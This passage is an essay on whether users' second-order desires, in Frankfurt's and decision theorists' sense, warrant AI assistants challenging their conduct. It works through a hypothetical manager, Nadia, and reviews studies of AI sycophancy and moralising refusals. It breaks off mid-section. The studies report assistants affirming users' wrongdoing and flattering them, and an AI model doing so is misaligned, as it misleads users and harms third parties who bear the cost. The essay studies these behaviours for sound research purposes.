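# Users' second-order desires to be morally challenged by their AI assistants

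## What is a second-order desire, and what is a moral challenge from an assistant?

A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires. A smoker who craves a cigarette but wishes the craving would go away has a first-order desire to smoke and a second-order desire not to want to. Philosophers use the distinction to describe conflicts in which people pursue one thing while wishing that a different desire moved them. A similar conflict can arise over how people want others to treat them. For example, someone may want a friend to speak up when they are about to behave badly, but resent the friend for doing so.

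An AI assistant, a conversational program built on a large language model that learns to produce text from a very large body of writing, can now occupy the friend's position. People bring it personal troubles as well as office work. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, cite surveys in which nearly half of American adults under 30 had sought relationship advice from AI. On reflection, a user may want the assistant to question their conduct, yet still dislike the questioning when it comes. The reflective want is the user's wish for challenge, and what they want from the assistant during the exchange is their present preference.

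### Frankfurt's account of the will

The term "second-order desire" comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (reprinted in Watson 1982, *Free Will*). Frankfurt argued that the structure of the will separates persons from other creatures. Animals want things, and some appear to deliberate, but he thought only humans also want to have or not to have particular desires.

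Frankfurt defines a first-order desire as a desire to do or not to do something. "A wants to X" can be true even if A feels nothing, sincerely denies wanting to X, or would rather die than X. Frankfurt therefore uses a separate term, "the will", for the desire that moves a person all the way to action, or would do so if the person acted. A settled intention is not enough to make a desire someone's will. If someone firmly intends to apologise but keeps quiet because a competing desire proves stronger, their will was the desire to keep quiet.

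"A wants to want to X" can describe two situations. A may only want to have the desire, without wanting to act on it, as a physician might want to feel an addict's craving without taking the drug. Or A may want the desire to X to be the one that moves A to act. Frankfurt calls only this stronger want a "second-order volition", and unlike the weaker one, it implies that A already wants to X. In his example, a man wants the desire to concentrate on his work to motivate what he does. He must already want to concentrate, since otherwise he would have no such desire to favour, but that desire may not prevail when he sits down at his desk.

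Frankfurt's best-known illustration compares two drug addicts who have the same physiological addiction and who both always give in. The unwilling addict wants the drug but struggles against it because he also wants to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to be his will. He identifies himself with that desire and withdraws from the other, which is why he can meaningfully say that the force driving him to the drug is not his own. The other addict is a wanton, Frankfurt's word for an agent who has no second-order volitions. He may feel just as torn, and he may plan cleverly how to get the drug, so he does not lack reason. But he never considers which desire he wants to prevail, and neither outcome is a defeat for him. Frankfurt counts animals and very young children as wantons and adds that adults can act wantonly more or less often.

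Second-order volitions need not be admirable. Frankfurt also describes a willing addict, who would try to renew his craving if it began to fade. In a footnote, he warns that people may judge their desires from a non-moral standpoint and may form second-order volitions capriciously. The definitions therefore don't guarantee that a reflective wish is wise, and whether it has any special authority is disputed. If a person's second-order desires conflict and the conflict stays unresolved, that person may have no second-order volition at all.

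### What counts as a moral challenge

Nadia, a hypothetical user, manages a small sales team. Some months ago she told her AI assistant to say so when she was making excuses. This was a standing instruction, a request that a user makes once and intends to apply to later conversations. This week her colleague Owen sent a client the wrong price list. Nadia had approved the list, but their director assumes the mistake was Owen's. Nadia explains all this to the assistant and asks for a message to the director that expresses regret for the error without correcting the assumption. She adds, "just write it".

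A moral challenge is a question, objection or reminder meant to get a user to reconsider whether an action, motive or value is right. Several other kinds of reply could be mistaken for one.

| Kind of reply | What the assistant might write to Nadia |
|---|---|
| Factual correction | "The list went out on Tuesday, not Monday. I have changed the date in the draft." |
| Refusal | "I can't help with this message." |
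| Scolding | "Letting someone else take the blame is cowardly. Good leaders always take responsibility." |
| Moral challenge | "The draft is below. You approved that list, and the director will go on thinking Owen got it wrong. Is that fair to him?" |

Factual correction deals with whether a claim is true. Nadia's message could contain no false sentences, and an assistant that checked only for factual errors would then have no objection.

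An assistant refuses when it does not deliver what the user requested. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this non-compliance, and they separately record the reason given and the language around it. Two of their categories for that language describe scolding well. A "negative stance" presents the request as wrong, and a "statement of principle" is a moral platitude unconnected to the user's circumstances. Li and colleagues sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and found that the refusals were strongly moralising, with most models justifying them on ethical grounds. Refusal and scolding thus often occur together, which may be why people equate moral challenge with them. However, a safety classifier had labelled the prompts unsafe, so the result does not show how often assistants moralise about ordinary requests, such as help with office email.

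In the sample challenge, the assistant objects but still provides the draft. At least one developer, the AI company Anthropic, wants its models to do both. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, says that if a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should still attempt the fix the user wants. It also describes flattery as corrosive and moralising as disrespectful, which leaves fairly little room for a moral challenge.

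A challenge also leaves the judgment to the user. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI, describes a pattern in which users asked for permission ("is this okay") on matters such as spending, dating and careers, and the AI acted as a moral arbiter. It told them what they "should" and "must" do, and they often adopted its judgments as their own standards. The question to Nadia about Owen instead leaves her to judge for herself.

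Challenges vary in force. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, sort replies into seven types and score them from 0 to 6: strong challenge, soft challenge, clarifying questions, neutral, omission, implicit validation and explicit validation. The question about Owen is probably a soft challenge. Their scheme treats a strong challenge to a valid claim as inappropriate pushback.

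### Sycophancy and preference training

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with, flatter or affirm users more than is warranted. Deserved agreement is not sycophantic, and neither is warmth alone. *FIGS* (2026), a method for evaluating sycophancy, criticises an earlier test, *ELEPHANT* (2025), for counting any acknowledgment of a user's feelings as sycophancy, even when it opens a correct and independent reply. *ELEPHANT* does identify two habits that are directly relevant to Nadia: affirming that the user is right when there is wrongdoing to point out, and accepting the assumptions in a request without question. If a user asks how to become more fearless after a near miss with a car, an assistant with the second habit offers tips on fearlessness and never suggests that the fear might be protective.

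In the preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues call affirming a user's actions, perspectives and self-image "social sycophancy". They tested eleven models, including GPT-4o, which affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. Some of the test statements resembled Nadia's situation, such as a plan to pretend that documents had been sent earlier and returned in the mail. For problematic statements like these, the models endorsed the action 47% of the time. Both endorsement figures count only explicit affirmation, but the preprint points out that a seemingly neutral reply can also affirm an action implicitly. If the assistant just writes Nadia's message, it arguably affirms what she is doing. In another experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI. Those who talked to a sycophantic version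 ended up about 25% more convinced that they were right and about 10% less willing to make repairs than those who talked to a non-sycophantic one.

Many researchers trace sycophancy to preference training, in which developers train a model to give answers that people rate highly. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) describe the steps in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Raters compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. The developer uses these comparisons to fit a reward r, a score for each answer, commonly by assuming that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any difference in score into a probability. Training then pushes the model towards high-scoring answers while penalising it for drifting too far from where it began. In the ideal case, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability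 multiplied by exp(βr), where β measures how hard the training pushes. If a model is equally likely to flatter or to correct before training, flattery scores one point higher, and β is 1, the trained model will flatter 73% of the time. Shapira and colleagues prove that, under light training, agreement with users' false beliefs rises whenever the reward scores agreeing answers above correcting ones on average.

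It is less clear whether raters favour agreement that much. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three sets of human comparisons and found only a weak overall preference for validating answers, with large differences between sets. When a user's moral or interpersonal claim was invalid, voters on the public site Chatbot Arena favoured the more validating answer by 23.4 percentage points, while raters in Community Alignment, which samples diverse values across five countries, favoured the less validating one by 2.3 points. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three open model families and found it largely in place before preference training began. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points in those four. The models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and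 the largest commercial systems may differ. Still, it looks as though preference training may amplify sycophancy but is not its only source.

Preference training uses judgments that people make while reading an answer, and those judgments mostly reflect what they want at that moment. A rater in Nadia's mood would mark down the question about Owen, and the rating would not reflect Nadia's earlier instruction.

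### What Nadia wants

Nadia's first-order desires are to get the message, to get it without comment, and to escape the director's displeasure. She quite possibly also wants to deal fairly with Owen. If she sends the message, the desire to escape blame will have been her will in Frankfurt's sense, whatever she intended when she instructed the assistant.

That instruction is the evidence that Nadia had any second-order desire. On a natural reading, she had noticed that she tends to act on her desire to look good, and she wanted to act on her desire to be honest instead. That would be a second-order volition, and by Frankfurt's logic she could hold it only if she already had some desire to be honest. But she literally asked for a remark from a piece of software.

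Her state of mind today is harder to read. She may resemble the unwilling addict, still wanting to be moved by her desire for honesty but acting against it, although nothing suggests that her urge to avoid blame is as irresistible as his craving. She may have changed her mind about excuses. She may be acting wantonly, with no view about which desire should move her. She might say "Just write it" in any of these cases, or simply because she is late for a meeting and wants no preamble. Askell and colleagues ask Claude to attend to a user's immediate desires, final goals, autonomy and wellbeing. In Nadia's case these seem to conflict.

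The harm to Owen is a reason to challenge Nadia whatever her own wishes, so a case without him helps to separate the harm from her wishes. Suppose Nadia asks for a note telling her running group that work has kept her away for a month, when in fact she couldn't be bothered to go. Nobody else loses much, so if a challenge still seems appropriate, the reason has to come from Nadia.

Nadia's case leaves open whether her earlier instruction was about her own motives or only about the assistant's behaviour. It is also unclear whether people commonly want to be challenged in this way, and whether they still want it when the challenge comes. If they do, we still need to explain why her earlier instruction should take priority over what she wants now, and whether a reply that questions her is a service she asked for or an intrusion. Without the instruction, the assistant could only have guessed that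 she wanted to be challenged, and even a good guess might not have entitled it to speak. She did give the instruction, but it is unclear whether three impatient words are enough to cancel it.

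## Is wanting to be challenged really a desire about one's desires?

Taken literally, "I want to be challenged" expresses a desire for someone else to do something. Nadia's instruction was about the assistant's replies and did not mention her own desires. Frankfurt applies the term "first-order" to desires to do something, so it has to be broadened slightly to include desires for something to happen. With that change, her wish for a question about Owen is first-order, like a wish for a cup of tea.

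A second-order desire often lies behind a request like Nadia's. A smoker who asks a colleague to hide his cigarettes probably does so only because he wants his craving to stop controlling what he does. To find out whether Nadia's case is similar, suppose the assistant questioned her every time and she kept sending misleading messages for the same reasons as before. If she would call that a failure, she wanted more than questions. Now suppose her excuses stopped without the assistant saying anything. If she would be just as pleased, she wanted the questions only as a means to that change.

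However, the desire behind the request may be first-order. In *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing*, the economist Ji (2025) recounts the philosopher Mele's example of a person who resists a piece of cake. A higher-order desire could explain this, but the person may only be settling a conflict between two first-order desires. Nadia could likewise have given her instruction because excuses had got her into trouble and she wanted to keep her job. She would then want a warning as a driver wants a beep when the car nears a wall, without any view about which of her desires should move her. Even Frankfurt's wanton could arrange such a warning, because he can plan.

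### Five wishes behind the same words

At least five different wishes could have led Nadia to give the same instruction.

| What Nadia might want | What would satisfy the wish | Type of desire |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's questions | The assistant asks them, whatever she does next | First-order |
| Freedom from her craving for approval | The craving does not determine what she does, though she may still feel it | Second-order |
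| For her desire to be fair to prevail when she acts | She corrects the director's assumption because that is fair to Owen | Second-order volition |
| An examination of her values, and perhaps a change in them | Someone examines them honestly, whether or not they survive | Partly first-order, partly second-order |
| To look open to criticism, to others or to herself | She or they form that impression | First-order |

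If Nadia only wants the questions, the assistant should ask whether the message is fair to Owen and give her the draft. If she then sends the message, the assistant has still done what she wanted, and asking again would add nothing. Even a stock question like "Is this an excuse?" at the end of every reply would satisfy this wish. Few people would want that for long, so a wish for questions and nothing else is probably rare.

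Nadia may be bothered by how badly she wants people to think well of her. Questions are one way to weaken that craving, but waiting an hour before writing to the director might work equally well. The assistant should withhold approval she hasn't earned and be careful about how it challenges her. Saying "I'd think more of you if you told him the truth" would give her another source of approval to seek. If she corrected the record to please the assistant, she would still be acting on the craving. It would be better for the assistant to say plainly that the message leaves the director with a false belief, and that she once asked for a warning about excuses.

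Nadia could resist the craving without acting from her desire to be fair. She might correct the record because she is angry with the director and enjoys contradicting him. If she wants fairness to be her motive, she has a second-order volition, and only acting from that motive will satisfy it. A refusal wouldn't help, because it could block the misleading message without making her any more inclined to be fair. *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, a course handout by Sider, gives two conditions for freedom of the will: the desire that moves a person is the one she wants to be moved by, and a different desire would have moved her if she had wanted that instead. Pressure could also fail, since Nadia doesn't meet the first condition if she tells the truth only because she dreads another reproach.

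The assistant can make it easier for Nadia to act out of fairness. It can remind her what Owen stands to lose, and put a second draft that includes the sentence "I approved the list" next to the one she asked for. She still has to choose between them. The director could not tell from the message alone whether she had fulfilled her wish, since she could have sent the same words out of fairness or fear.

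Nadia may also want to examine whether her own standards are right. If she examined them honestly, she might decide that managers owe their staff more protection than she had assumed, or that her rule against excuses is too harsh and sometimes stops her from giving a reasonable explanation. An assistant that steered her towards a conclusion it had already chosen would frustrate this wish. It could instead ask, "What do you owe someone on your team when the mistake was partly yours?" She is unlikely to want to discuss that while waiting for a draft, so the assistant might mention Owen briefly now and offer to return to the larger question later.

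The wish to have one's values examined fits Frankfurt's scheme less well. Normally, if Nadia wants a certain desire to move her, she already has that desire. Frankfurt discusses a possible exception in a footnote, in which someone admires another person so much that he wants to be moved by whatever moves that person, without knowing what it is. Similarly, Nadia may want to be moved by whichever values survive the examination, and she may not hold any of them yet. There is a further puzzle about how a person can want values she does not yet grasp.

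Finally, Nadia may want to look like someone who takes criticism well. Giving the instruction may have satisfied that wish. A compliment on her openness would satisfy it again without any challenge, but it would be sycophantic if she has shown no openness today. The assistant should instead ask the question she requested, without the praise. If her concern is how she sees herself, an illusion might be enough. But if she wants to see herself as open to criticism only if she really is, her wish is stronger and an illusion would not satisfy it.

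It can be hard for people to tell whether they have a second-order preference or only a belief that it is good to think a certain way. In a discussion of *Stanovich on CEV*, a forum post about conflicts among a person's preferences, one commenter asks how to distinguish the two and gives the example of a smoker who thinks it is good to think that smoking is bad. Similarly, Nadia could sincerely report that she wants to welcome criticism when she only believes that good managers welcome it.

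### Wanting to feel challenged without changing

Frankfurt's physician treats people addicted to narcotics and believes he could help them more if he knew what it was like to want the drug. He therefore wants to want it. If he wants a genuine desire, and not just the sensations that accompany one, he wants to feel some inclination to take the drug. Yet he may be fully determined not to take it, and may arrange things so that he couldn't get any if the craving came. Giving him the drug now might satisfy none of his desires. Frankfurt concludes that a wish this limited has no bearing on what the physician wants his will to be.

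Some people may want moral challenge the way the physician wants the craving. Tomas, another hypothetical user, eats meat and asks his assistant to question him about it. He feels the pull of the arguments for an hour, then cooks a steak, as he had always intended. He would be dismayed if he could no longer enjoy it. He wants to feel inclined to change, but he doesn't want that inclination to affect what he eats.

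Tomas may have a good reason for this. Perhaps his daughter has become a vegetarian and he wants to understand her, much as the physician wants to understand his patients. He may also feel that an hour of discomfort entitles him to carry on as before, in which case the questioning helps to preserve his habit. Or he may want to feel the sting of a good objection without wanting to have any desire to eat differently. He would then lack even the physician's second-order desire, by Frankfurt's test.

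The assistant can give Tomas serious questions in all of these cases. It doesn't need to press him for a change he hasn't asked for, but it also shouldn't congratulate him on his moral growth. Nadia's case would be different even if she wanted the same thing. She might enjoy a brief pang about Owen and then send the message, leaving him with the blame. Her wish to feel challenged would already be satisfied, but the assistant might still have reason to raise the matter again because of the harm to Owen.

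### Preferences about preferences

Decision theorists usually work with preferences, which compare alternatives, rather than single desires. They write A ≻ B to mean that someone prefers A to B. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers commonly treat the alternatives as states of the world, represented as sentences or propositions. This makes it easy to write down a preference about a preference. Nadia's preference for affirmation is itself a state of the world, so she can rank it against other states.

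Richard Jeffrey used this idea in *Preference Among Preferences* (1974), which Ji credits with the first formal illustration of such a case. Jeffrey's heavy smoker prefers smoking to abstaining, but he would prefer to have the opposite preference. With S for smoking and N for abstaining, his two preferences are:

S ≻ N

(N ≻ S) ≻ (S ≻ N)

Preferring a preference is not quite the same as desiring a desire. Ji uses the first phrase to mean preferring to behave as if one had the preference, and illustrates the difference with a woman called Amy who finds the dishes undone. She may be upset because they are dirty, or because her husband chose not to do them. Even when he does them willingly, she may be upset because she knows he dislikes it. This last complaint is about his desires, so doing the dishes doesn't resolve it. Nadia could have a similar complaint about herself. She might leave the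 assistant's challenges switched on for years, as someone who preferred them would, and still regret hating every one.

### Nadia's ranking worked through

Suppose the assistant can affirm what Nadia is doing (A) or challenge it (C), but not both. She prefers affirmation, so A ≻ C. But she wishes she preferred challenge, so (C ≻ A) ≻ (A ≻ C). The numbers show how good she currently considers each of the four possible situations.

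| | Assistant affirms | Assistant challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia prefers affirmation | 1 | 0 |
| Nadia prefers challenge | 4 | 3 |

In both rows, affirmation is worth 1 more than challenge. In both columns, preferring challenge is worth 3 more than preferring affirmation. When Nadia asks for the message, she can choose the reply but not her preference. She is in the top row, where affirmation is worth 1 and challenge is worth 0, so she chooses affirmation.

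Nadia would contradict herself only if she ranked affirmation above challenge and also challenge above affirmation. She ranks only affirmation above challenge. The "C ≻ A" in her second-order preference describes how she would like to be, and someone who is wet can wish to be dry without being both. Her preferences are consistent because they rank the four situations in a single order (4, 3, 1, 0). She hasn't changed her mind either, and she can hold both preferences at the moment she types "just write it".

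A critic could object that Nadia should be glad she prefers affirmation, because if she preferred challenge she would choose it, and she thinks challenge is worse. The critic is right that the situation worth 4 is out of reach, because someone who preferred challenge would not pick affirmation. But of the realistic outcomes, preferring affirmation and getting it is worth 1, and preferring challenge and getting it is worth 3, so on these numbers she would still welcome the change.

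More generally, suppose Nadia thinks affirmation is better than challenge by an amount a, and that being a person who prefers challenge is better by an amount b. She gains from the change only if b is greater than a. If b is zero, the critic is right, because she then values her preferences only for the replies they bring her. The example therefore depends on her caring what sort of person she is, which does not seem irrational.

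Ji finds a related limitation in a theory by the philosopher Halldén, who measured the value of preferring one thing to another by how much better the first thing is. In Halldén's thought experiment, a patient facing brain surgery must lose either the ability to tell water from gasoline or the ability to tell orange juice from grape juice, and would obviously keep the ability to recognise gasoline. But as Ji points out, the theory treats the patient's present preferences as already ideal. Applied to Nadia, it would count her preference for affirmation as valuable because she likes affirmation, and it could not account for her wish to like something else.

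The sizes of a and b also affect what people do about such conflicts. *Stanovich on CEV* quotes the psychologist Keith Stanovich, who imagines a smoker called John. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal to base an AI's goals on what people would want after idealised reflection.) John wishes he did not want to smoke. If that wish matters more to him than smoking does, he may see his doctor or avoid smoky bars. If smoking matters more, he probably won't take strong measures, and the wish may fade. Nadia's standing instruction looks like a precaution similar to avoiding smoky bars, which is some evidence that b was greater than a when she gave it.

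Stanovich thinks these mismatches cause problems even when they involve no contradiction. The struggle to resolve them can make first-order preferences less stable and more sensitive to context, which can lead people to violate the basic axioms of utility theory. If he is right, Nadia might choose affirmation on a hectic Tuesday and challenge on a quiet Friday without having learned anything in between. Her choices over the week could then be inconsistent even if her preferences on each day were consistent.

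### Ranking whole rankings

With only two possible replies, Nadia has two strict rankings to compare. If the assistant can also supply the draft without comment (P), there are six. Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, proposed that people can rank whole rankings by how moral they are, which he called a meta-ranking. Suppose Nadia's present ranking is A ≻ P ≻ C and the one she most admires is C ≻ P ≻ A. She might place P ≻ C ≻ A between them, the ranking of someone who prefers no comment to a challenge and a challenge to flattery. She could count a move to that ranking as progress, even though she would then choose the draft without comment over a challenge.

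Sen wanted this extra structure because he thought economists expected too much of a single ordering. The blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) quotes his list of what one ordering is supposed to do: reflect a person's interests, represent their welfare, summarise their idea of what should be done, and describe their actual choices. "Can one preference ordering do all these things?" he asks. Nadia's request for the message shows what she chooses, but it is weaker evidence of her welfare and may be very weak evidence of what she thinks she ought to do. Preference training also relies on choices, so a developer who read the resulting scores as a measure of all four would make the mistake Sen described.

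However, a meta-ranking doesn't determine which reply the assistant should give. Nadia could wish she preferred being challenged and still not want the assistant to challenge her, perhaps because she has noticed that questions only make her defensive. She could also want the questions without wanting to change her desires.

Her choices between replies may not reveal which of these she wants. In Ji's basic model, which sets aside how much a person likes the outcomes themselves, the value of choosing option x from a menu M is

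V(x, M) = v(x) − v(r(M))

Here v scores the options by the person's ideal ranking, and r(M) is the option on the menu that she judges her choice against. Suppose Nadia's ideal ranking scores challenge 1 and affirmation 0. If she judges herself against the best available option, choosing affirmation scores −1 and choosing challenge scores 0. An assistant that could only challenge her would also score 0, and it would spare her the risk of choosing badly. If she judges herself against the worst option, choosing challenge scores 1, but only while affirmation is there to turn down, so she would want the assistant to keep offering both.

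If the menu stays the same, the subtracted term is the same for every reply and can't affect which one ranks highest. Ji concludes that this kind of second-order preference is then indistinguishable in behaviour from an ordinary first-order one. Someone who watched Nadia choose between affirmation and challenge a hundred times therefore couldn't tell from her choices alone whether she wished to be different. Letting her choose between an assistant that always challenges her and one that asks each time might reveal more, although her liking for affirmation would influence that choice too.

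## Do people want to be morally challenged, and do they still want it while it happens?

Researchers have three chances to find out how people feel about being challenged. Before a conversation, they can ask what people want from an assistant. During it, they can record which replies people like, or which assistant they prefer to keep talking to. Afterwards, they can ask whether the conversation was worth having. Nadia said what she wanted beforehand in her standing instruction, and during the exchange with "just write it". She hasn't yet had a chance to look back on it.

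Her three answers could all be sincere and still differ, so evidence about one is weak evidence about the others. The last two are hard to separate in practice, because experimenters often ask all their questions within minutes of a chat. The difference then depends mainly on what they ask. Asking whether someone enjoyed the conversation and would come back measures something close to their present preference, while asking what they got out of it comes a little closer to measuring a considered judgment.

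### What people say they want beforehand

The evidence on what people want before they are challenged mostly concerns things related to moral challenge, such as truthfulness, support and self-improvement. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites an international survey by Coelho and Hale in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. That is encouraging, but someone can want an assistant to get its facts right without wanting to hear about their own conduct.

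Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, asked more directly about personal advice. In the first of their five studies, 228 American adults described a situation they wanted advice on, then rated how important it was to get different kinds of support, either from someone close to them or from an AI. People cared much less about getting understanding and care from an AI than from a person (by 0.77 standard deviations), and less about getting validation and recognition of their strengths (by 0.64). There was no significant difference for practical advice or new perspectives.

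So people don't seem to go to an AI mainly for validation, or at least they look for it more from friends and family. But this doesn't show that they want an AI to question them. A "new perspective" could be a reminder of what Owen stands to lose or a tip about a cheaper flat.

Some users ask for less agreement. Ahmed and Sultana (2026) analysed Reddit discussions and found people testing assistants for sycophancy, for example by comparing answers across platforms or checking them for inconsistency. People also wrote their own prompts to reduce it, including some that gave the assistant a particular persona. These users did what Nadia did, and their effort is better evidence that they want less agreement than a survey answer would be. But people who discuss sycophancy on Reddit are unlikely to be typical, and many of them may want honest feedback on their code or writing rather than moral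 challenge.

People might also want to be challenged because they want to be better people. Reynolds (2020), writing for the British Psychological Society, mentions a study in which 78% of people wanted more of at least one of five broad personality traits, such as extraversion or conscientiousness. Moral traits appear to be a lower priority. In *Do People Want to Be More Moral?*, Sun and Goodwin (2020) asked 800 people to rate their own traits and say how much they wanted to change each one, and asked similar questions of 958 people who knew them well. Both groups wanted less change in honesty, compassion and fairness than in traits such as anxiety, sociability and productiveness.

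The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how much of each trait people already had, so people's belief that they are already honest enough doesn't fully explain it. *What's in It for Me?* (2025) attributes the low priority of moral improvement to beliefs about how much it would reduce a person's own well-being. Leach and Iyer (2023) argue that people also want to see themselves as good and consistent. Planning to become better conflicts with that because it implies that they aren't good enough now.

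Sun and Goodwin also found that people generally wanted to improve more on the traits where they were weaker, but this pattern was less pronounced for moral traits. Someone who makes a lot of excuses may therefore feel little desire to stop, and the people who most need a moral challenge may not request one.

These results give some reason to doubt that the wish for challenge is widespread, but they don't show how common it is. Sun and Goodwin's comparison is relative, and a person can want honesty less than calm and still want it. Their questions were also about traits rather than the wish to be challenged. Nadia might think she is honest enough in general and still want a warning on bad days, while someone else might strongly want to be kinder but prefer to work on it alone.

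People's advance answers also depend on how they expect a challenge to feel, and they may be wrong about that. *Selective Exposure Partly Relies on Faulty Affective Forecasts* (Dorison, Minson and Rogers, 2019) found this error in people's predictions about hearing opposing political views. Clinton voters felt less bad while watching Donald Trump's inaugural address than they had predicted. Democrats and Republicans made the same mistake about speeches by senators from the other party. People whose forecasts were corrected became more willing to hear the other side.

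If moral challenges work the same way, some people who say they don't want them would mind them less than they expect. Nadia may have made the opposite mistake, asking for questions that annoyed her more than she expected. The political result may not carry over, though, because a senator's speech criticises a position that millions of people hold, while the question about Owen is about something Nadia did this week.

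### What people like and choose during the exchange

Another study by Ibrahim and colleagues is the most direct test of what people want in the moment. Five hundred people described a personal situation and discussed it briefly with three assistants, which they knew only as A, B and C. One assistant affirmed the user's views, one gave several perspectives without taking sides, and one questioned the user's views and offered counterarguments. All three ran on GPT-4o. Participants then picked the assistant they most wanted to keep talking to.

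A majority, 54.6%, picked the sycophantic assistant, compared with about 33% expected by chance. Neither the topic nor the order of the chats made a significant difference. The study's test statistic (chi-squared = 103.35) fits only a 125 to 102 split of the remaining 227 people between the other two assistants, but it doesn't show which assistant got more. So a sizeable minority, either 20% or 25% of the total, wanted to keep talking to the assistant that had just argued with them.

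In explaining their votes, people who chose the sycophantic assistant were more likely than the rest to say it had understood them best, and more likely than those who chose the challenging assistant to say it was the easiest to talk to. They were no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging assistant more often said it gave the most objective advice.

After three turns with each assistant, the participants said which one they wanted to keep talking to, but not which one they would endorse on reflection, that is, approve of after calm and informed thought. Their votes therefore don't show that most of them oppose moral challenge. Some might admit a day later that the challenging assistant would have done them more good. Others might stand by their choice, since wanting to feel understood is a good reason to prefer one listener to another.

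People can also enjoy agreement while recognizing it as sycophantic. TechRadar's *I find it sycophantic, but it gives me dopamine hits* takes its title from a user who felt both ways. One user's remark shows that this happens, but not how common it is.

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that letting users select a style is unlikely to be enough to prevent sycophancy, because so many will select the sycophantic one. The conclusion seems right for people who choose whatever feels easiest at the time. It is less clearly right for Nadia, who chose months earlier and might choose differently today.

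People show a similar preference when they rate single conversations. In the three experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, 2,405 people received replies that either affirmed or disapproved of what a user had done, usually in a conflict with someone else. In two experiments, participants imagined being in a dilemma. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own in live chats. Participants rated the affirming replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the affirming assistant somewhat more and were about 13% more likely to want to use it again. In the live chats, the quality ratings differed by about half a point on a seven-point scale.

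These experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. We therefore can't tell from the results how much people were drawn to approval and how much they were put off by disapproval. A question like the one about Owen falls somewhere between approval and disapproval.

Cheng and colleagues also told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had written the same reply. People gave higher ratings when they believed the writer was human, by about one point for moral trust. The human label improved ratings in general, so this isn't specific evidence that people accept criticism better from humans, though Nadia might resent a question less if it came from a friend.

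Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss social media moderation, the four-day week and a ban on single-use plastics with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The "objective" version was told to judge claims on their merits, disagree when appropriate and stay respectful. Two others were mildly and strongly sycophantic, and the baseline had no special instructions. On a five-point scale, people rated the objective version lower on average for respect than the strongly sycophantic one (3.66 against 4.47). They also rated it lower than the baseline for satisfaction (3.76 against 4.41) and trust (3.73 against 4.26).

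All of the objective version's scores are above the midpoint of the scale, so although people liked it less than the alternatives, on average they didn't dislike it. The same is probably true of many challenges that people would describe as annoying.

In separate tests without participants, Naveed and Fain asked each version questions and then pressed it repeatedly to accept a wrong answer. The objective version finished with the right answer 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%. The objective version, which people rated lowest, was thus the most reliable under pressure. This doesn't mean that people knowingly preferred wrong answers, because the accuracy tests and the conversations were different tasks. Policy debates also differ from questions about one's own conduct, where being challenged could hurt more.

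However, the sycophantic versions got about as much approval as the baseline version, perhaps because the baseline already agreed with people so often. In tests where a user stated a view and there were two possible answers, the baseline gave the user's answer 72% to 80% of the time.

### Is it the disagreement or the delivery?

People may have marked down the objective version for disagreeing, or for sounding cold while it disagreed. Naveed and Fain's instructions changed both the disagreement and the tone, so their study can't separate the two. If tone is the problem, a better-worded question might leave Nadia with little to resent.

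In an experiment reported in PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, people enjoyed sycophantic chatbots mainly because the chatbots validated them, but their attitudes became more extreme and more certain mainly because the chatbots presented facts one-sidedly. An assistant might therefore be able to present the other side without losing much goodwill, as long as it also acknowledges what is reasonable in the user's position.

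A friendly tone is not enough by itself. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied tone separately from content, making some replies warm and human-like and others neutral and machine-like. Tone had no significant effect on how people rated the quality of the reply or on whether they would return. Together with the result about validation, this suggests that people mind being told they are wrong more than they mind an impersonal voice. Before the question about Owen, telling Nadia "you were under pressure, and the client had to hear something quickly" might help more than a cheerful greeting. The assistant should say this only if it is true, because otherwise it would be using flattery to deliver criticism.

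The evidence is mixed on whether people recognise a challenge as fair. According to PsyPost, participants tended to see disagreeable chatbots as highly biased and sycophantic ones as unbiased. Cheng and colleagues also found that people often described sycophantic assistants as "objective", "fair" or "honest". But in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, the people who chose the challenging assistant praised its objectivity. This may be because they had just talked to all three assistants. Someone who has only used an agreeable assistant has nothing to compare it with, and may not notice that anything is missing. This explanation is a guess, since none of these experiments was designed to test it.

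### Three weeks of challenge

People put off by one awkward conversation might get used to being challenged, so Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Some used no AI, and the rest had twelve conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant. The researchers chose topics in which the user was considering, or had already done, something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. These topics are closer to Nadia's situation than a debate about plastics is.

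The researchers made the assistant challenging by inserting a hidden exchange before each conversation. In it, a user appeared to ask the model to point out flaws and contradictions in their reasoning. The assistant therefore received something like Nadia's instruction, although the people talking to it had never given it.

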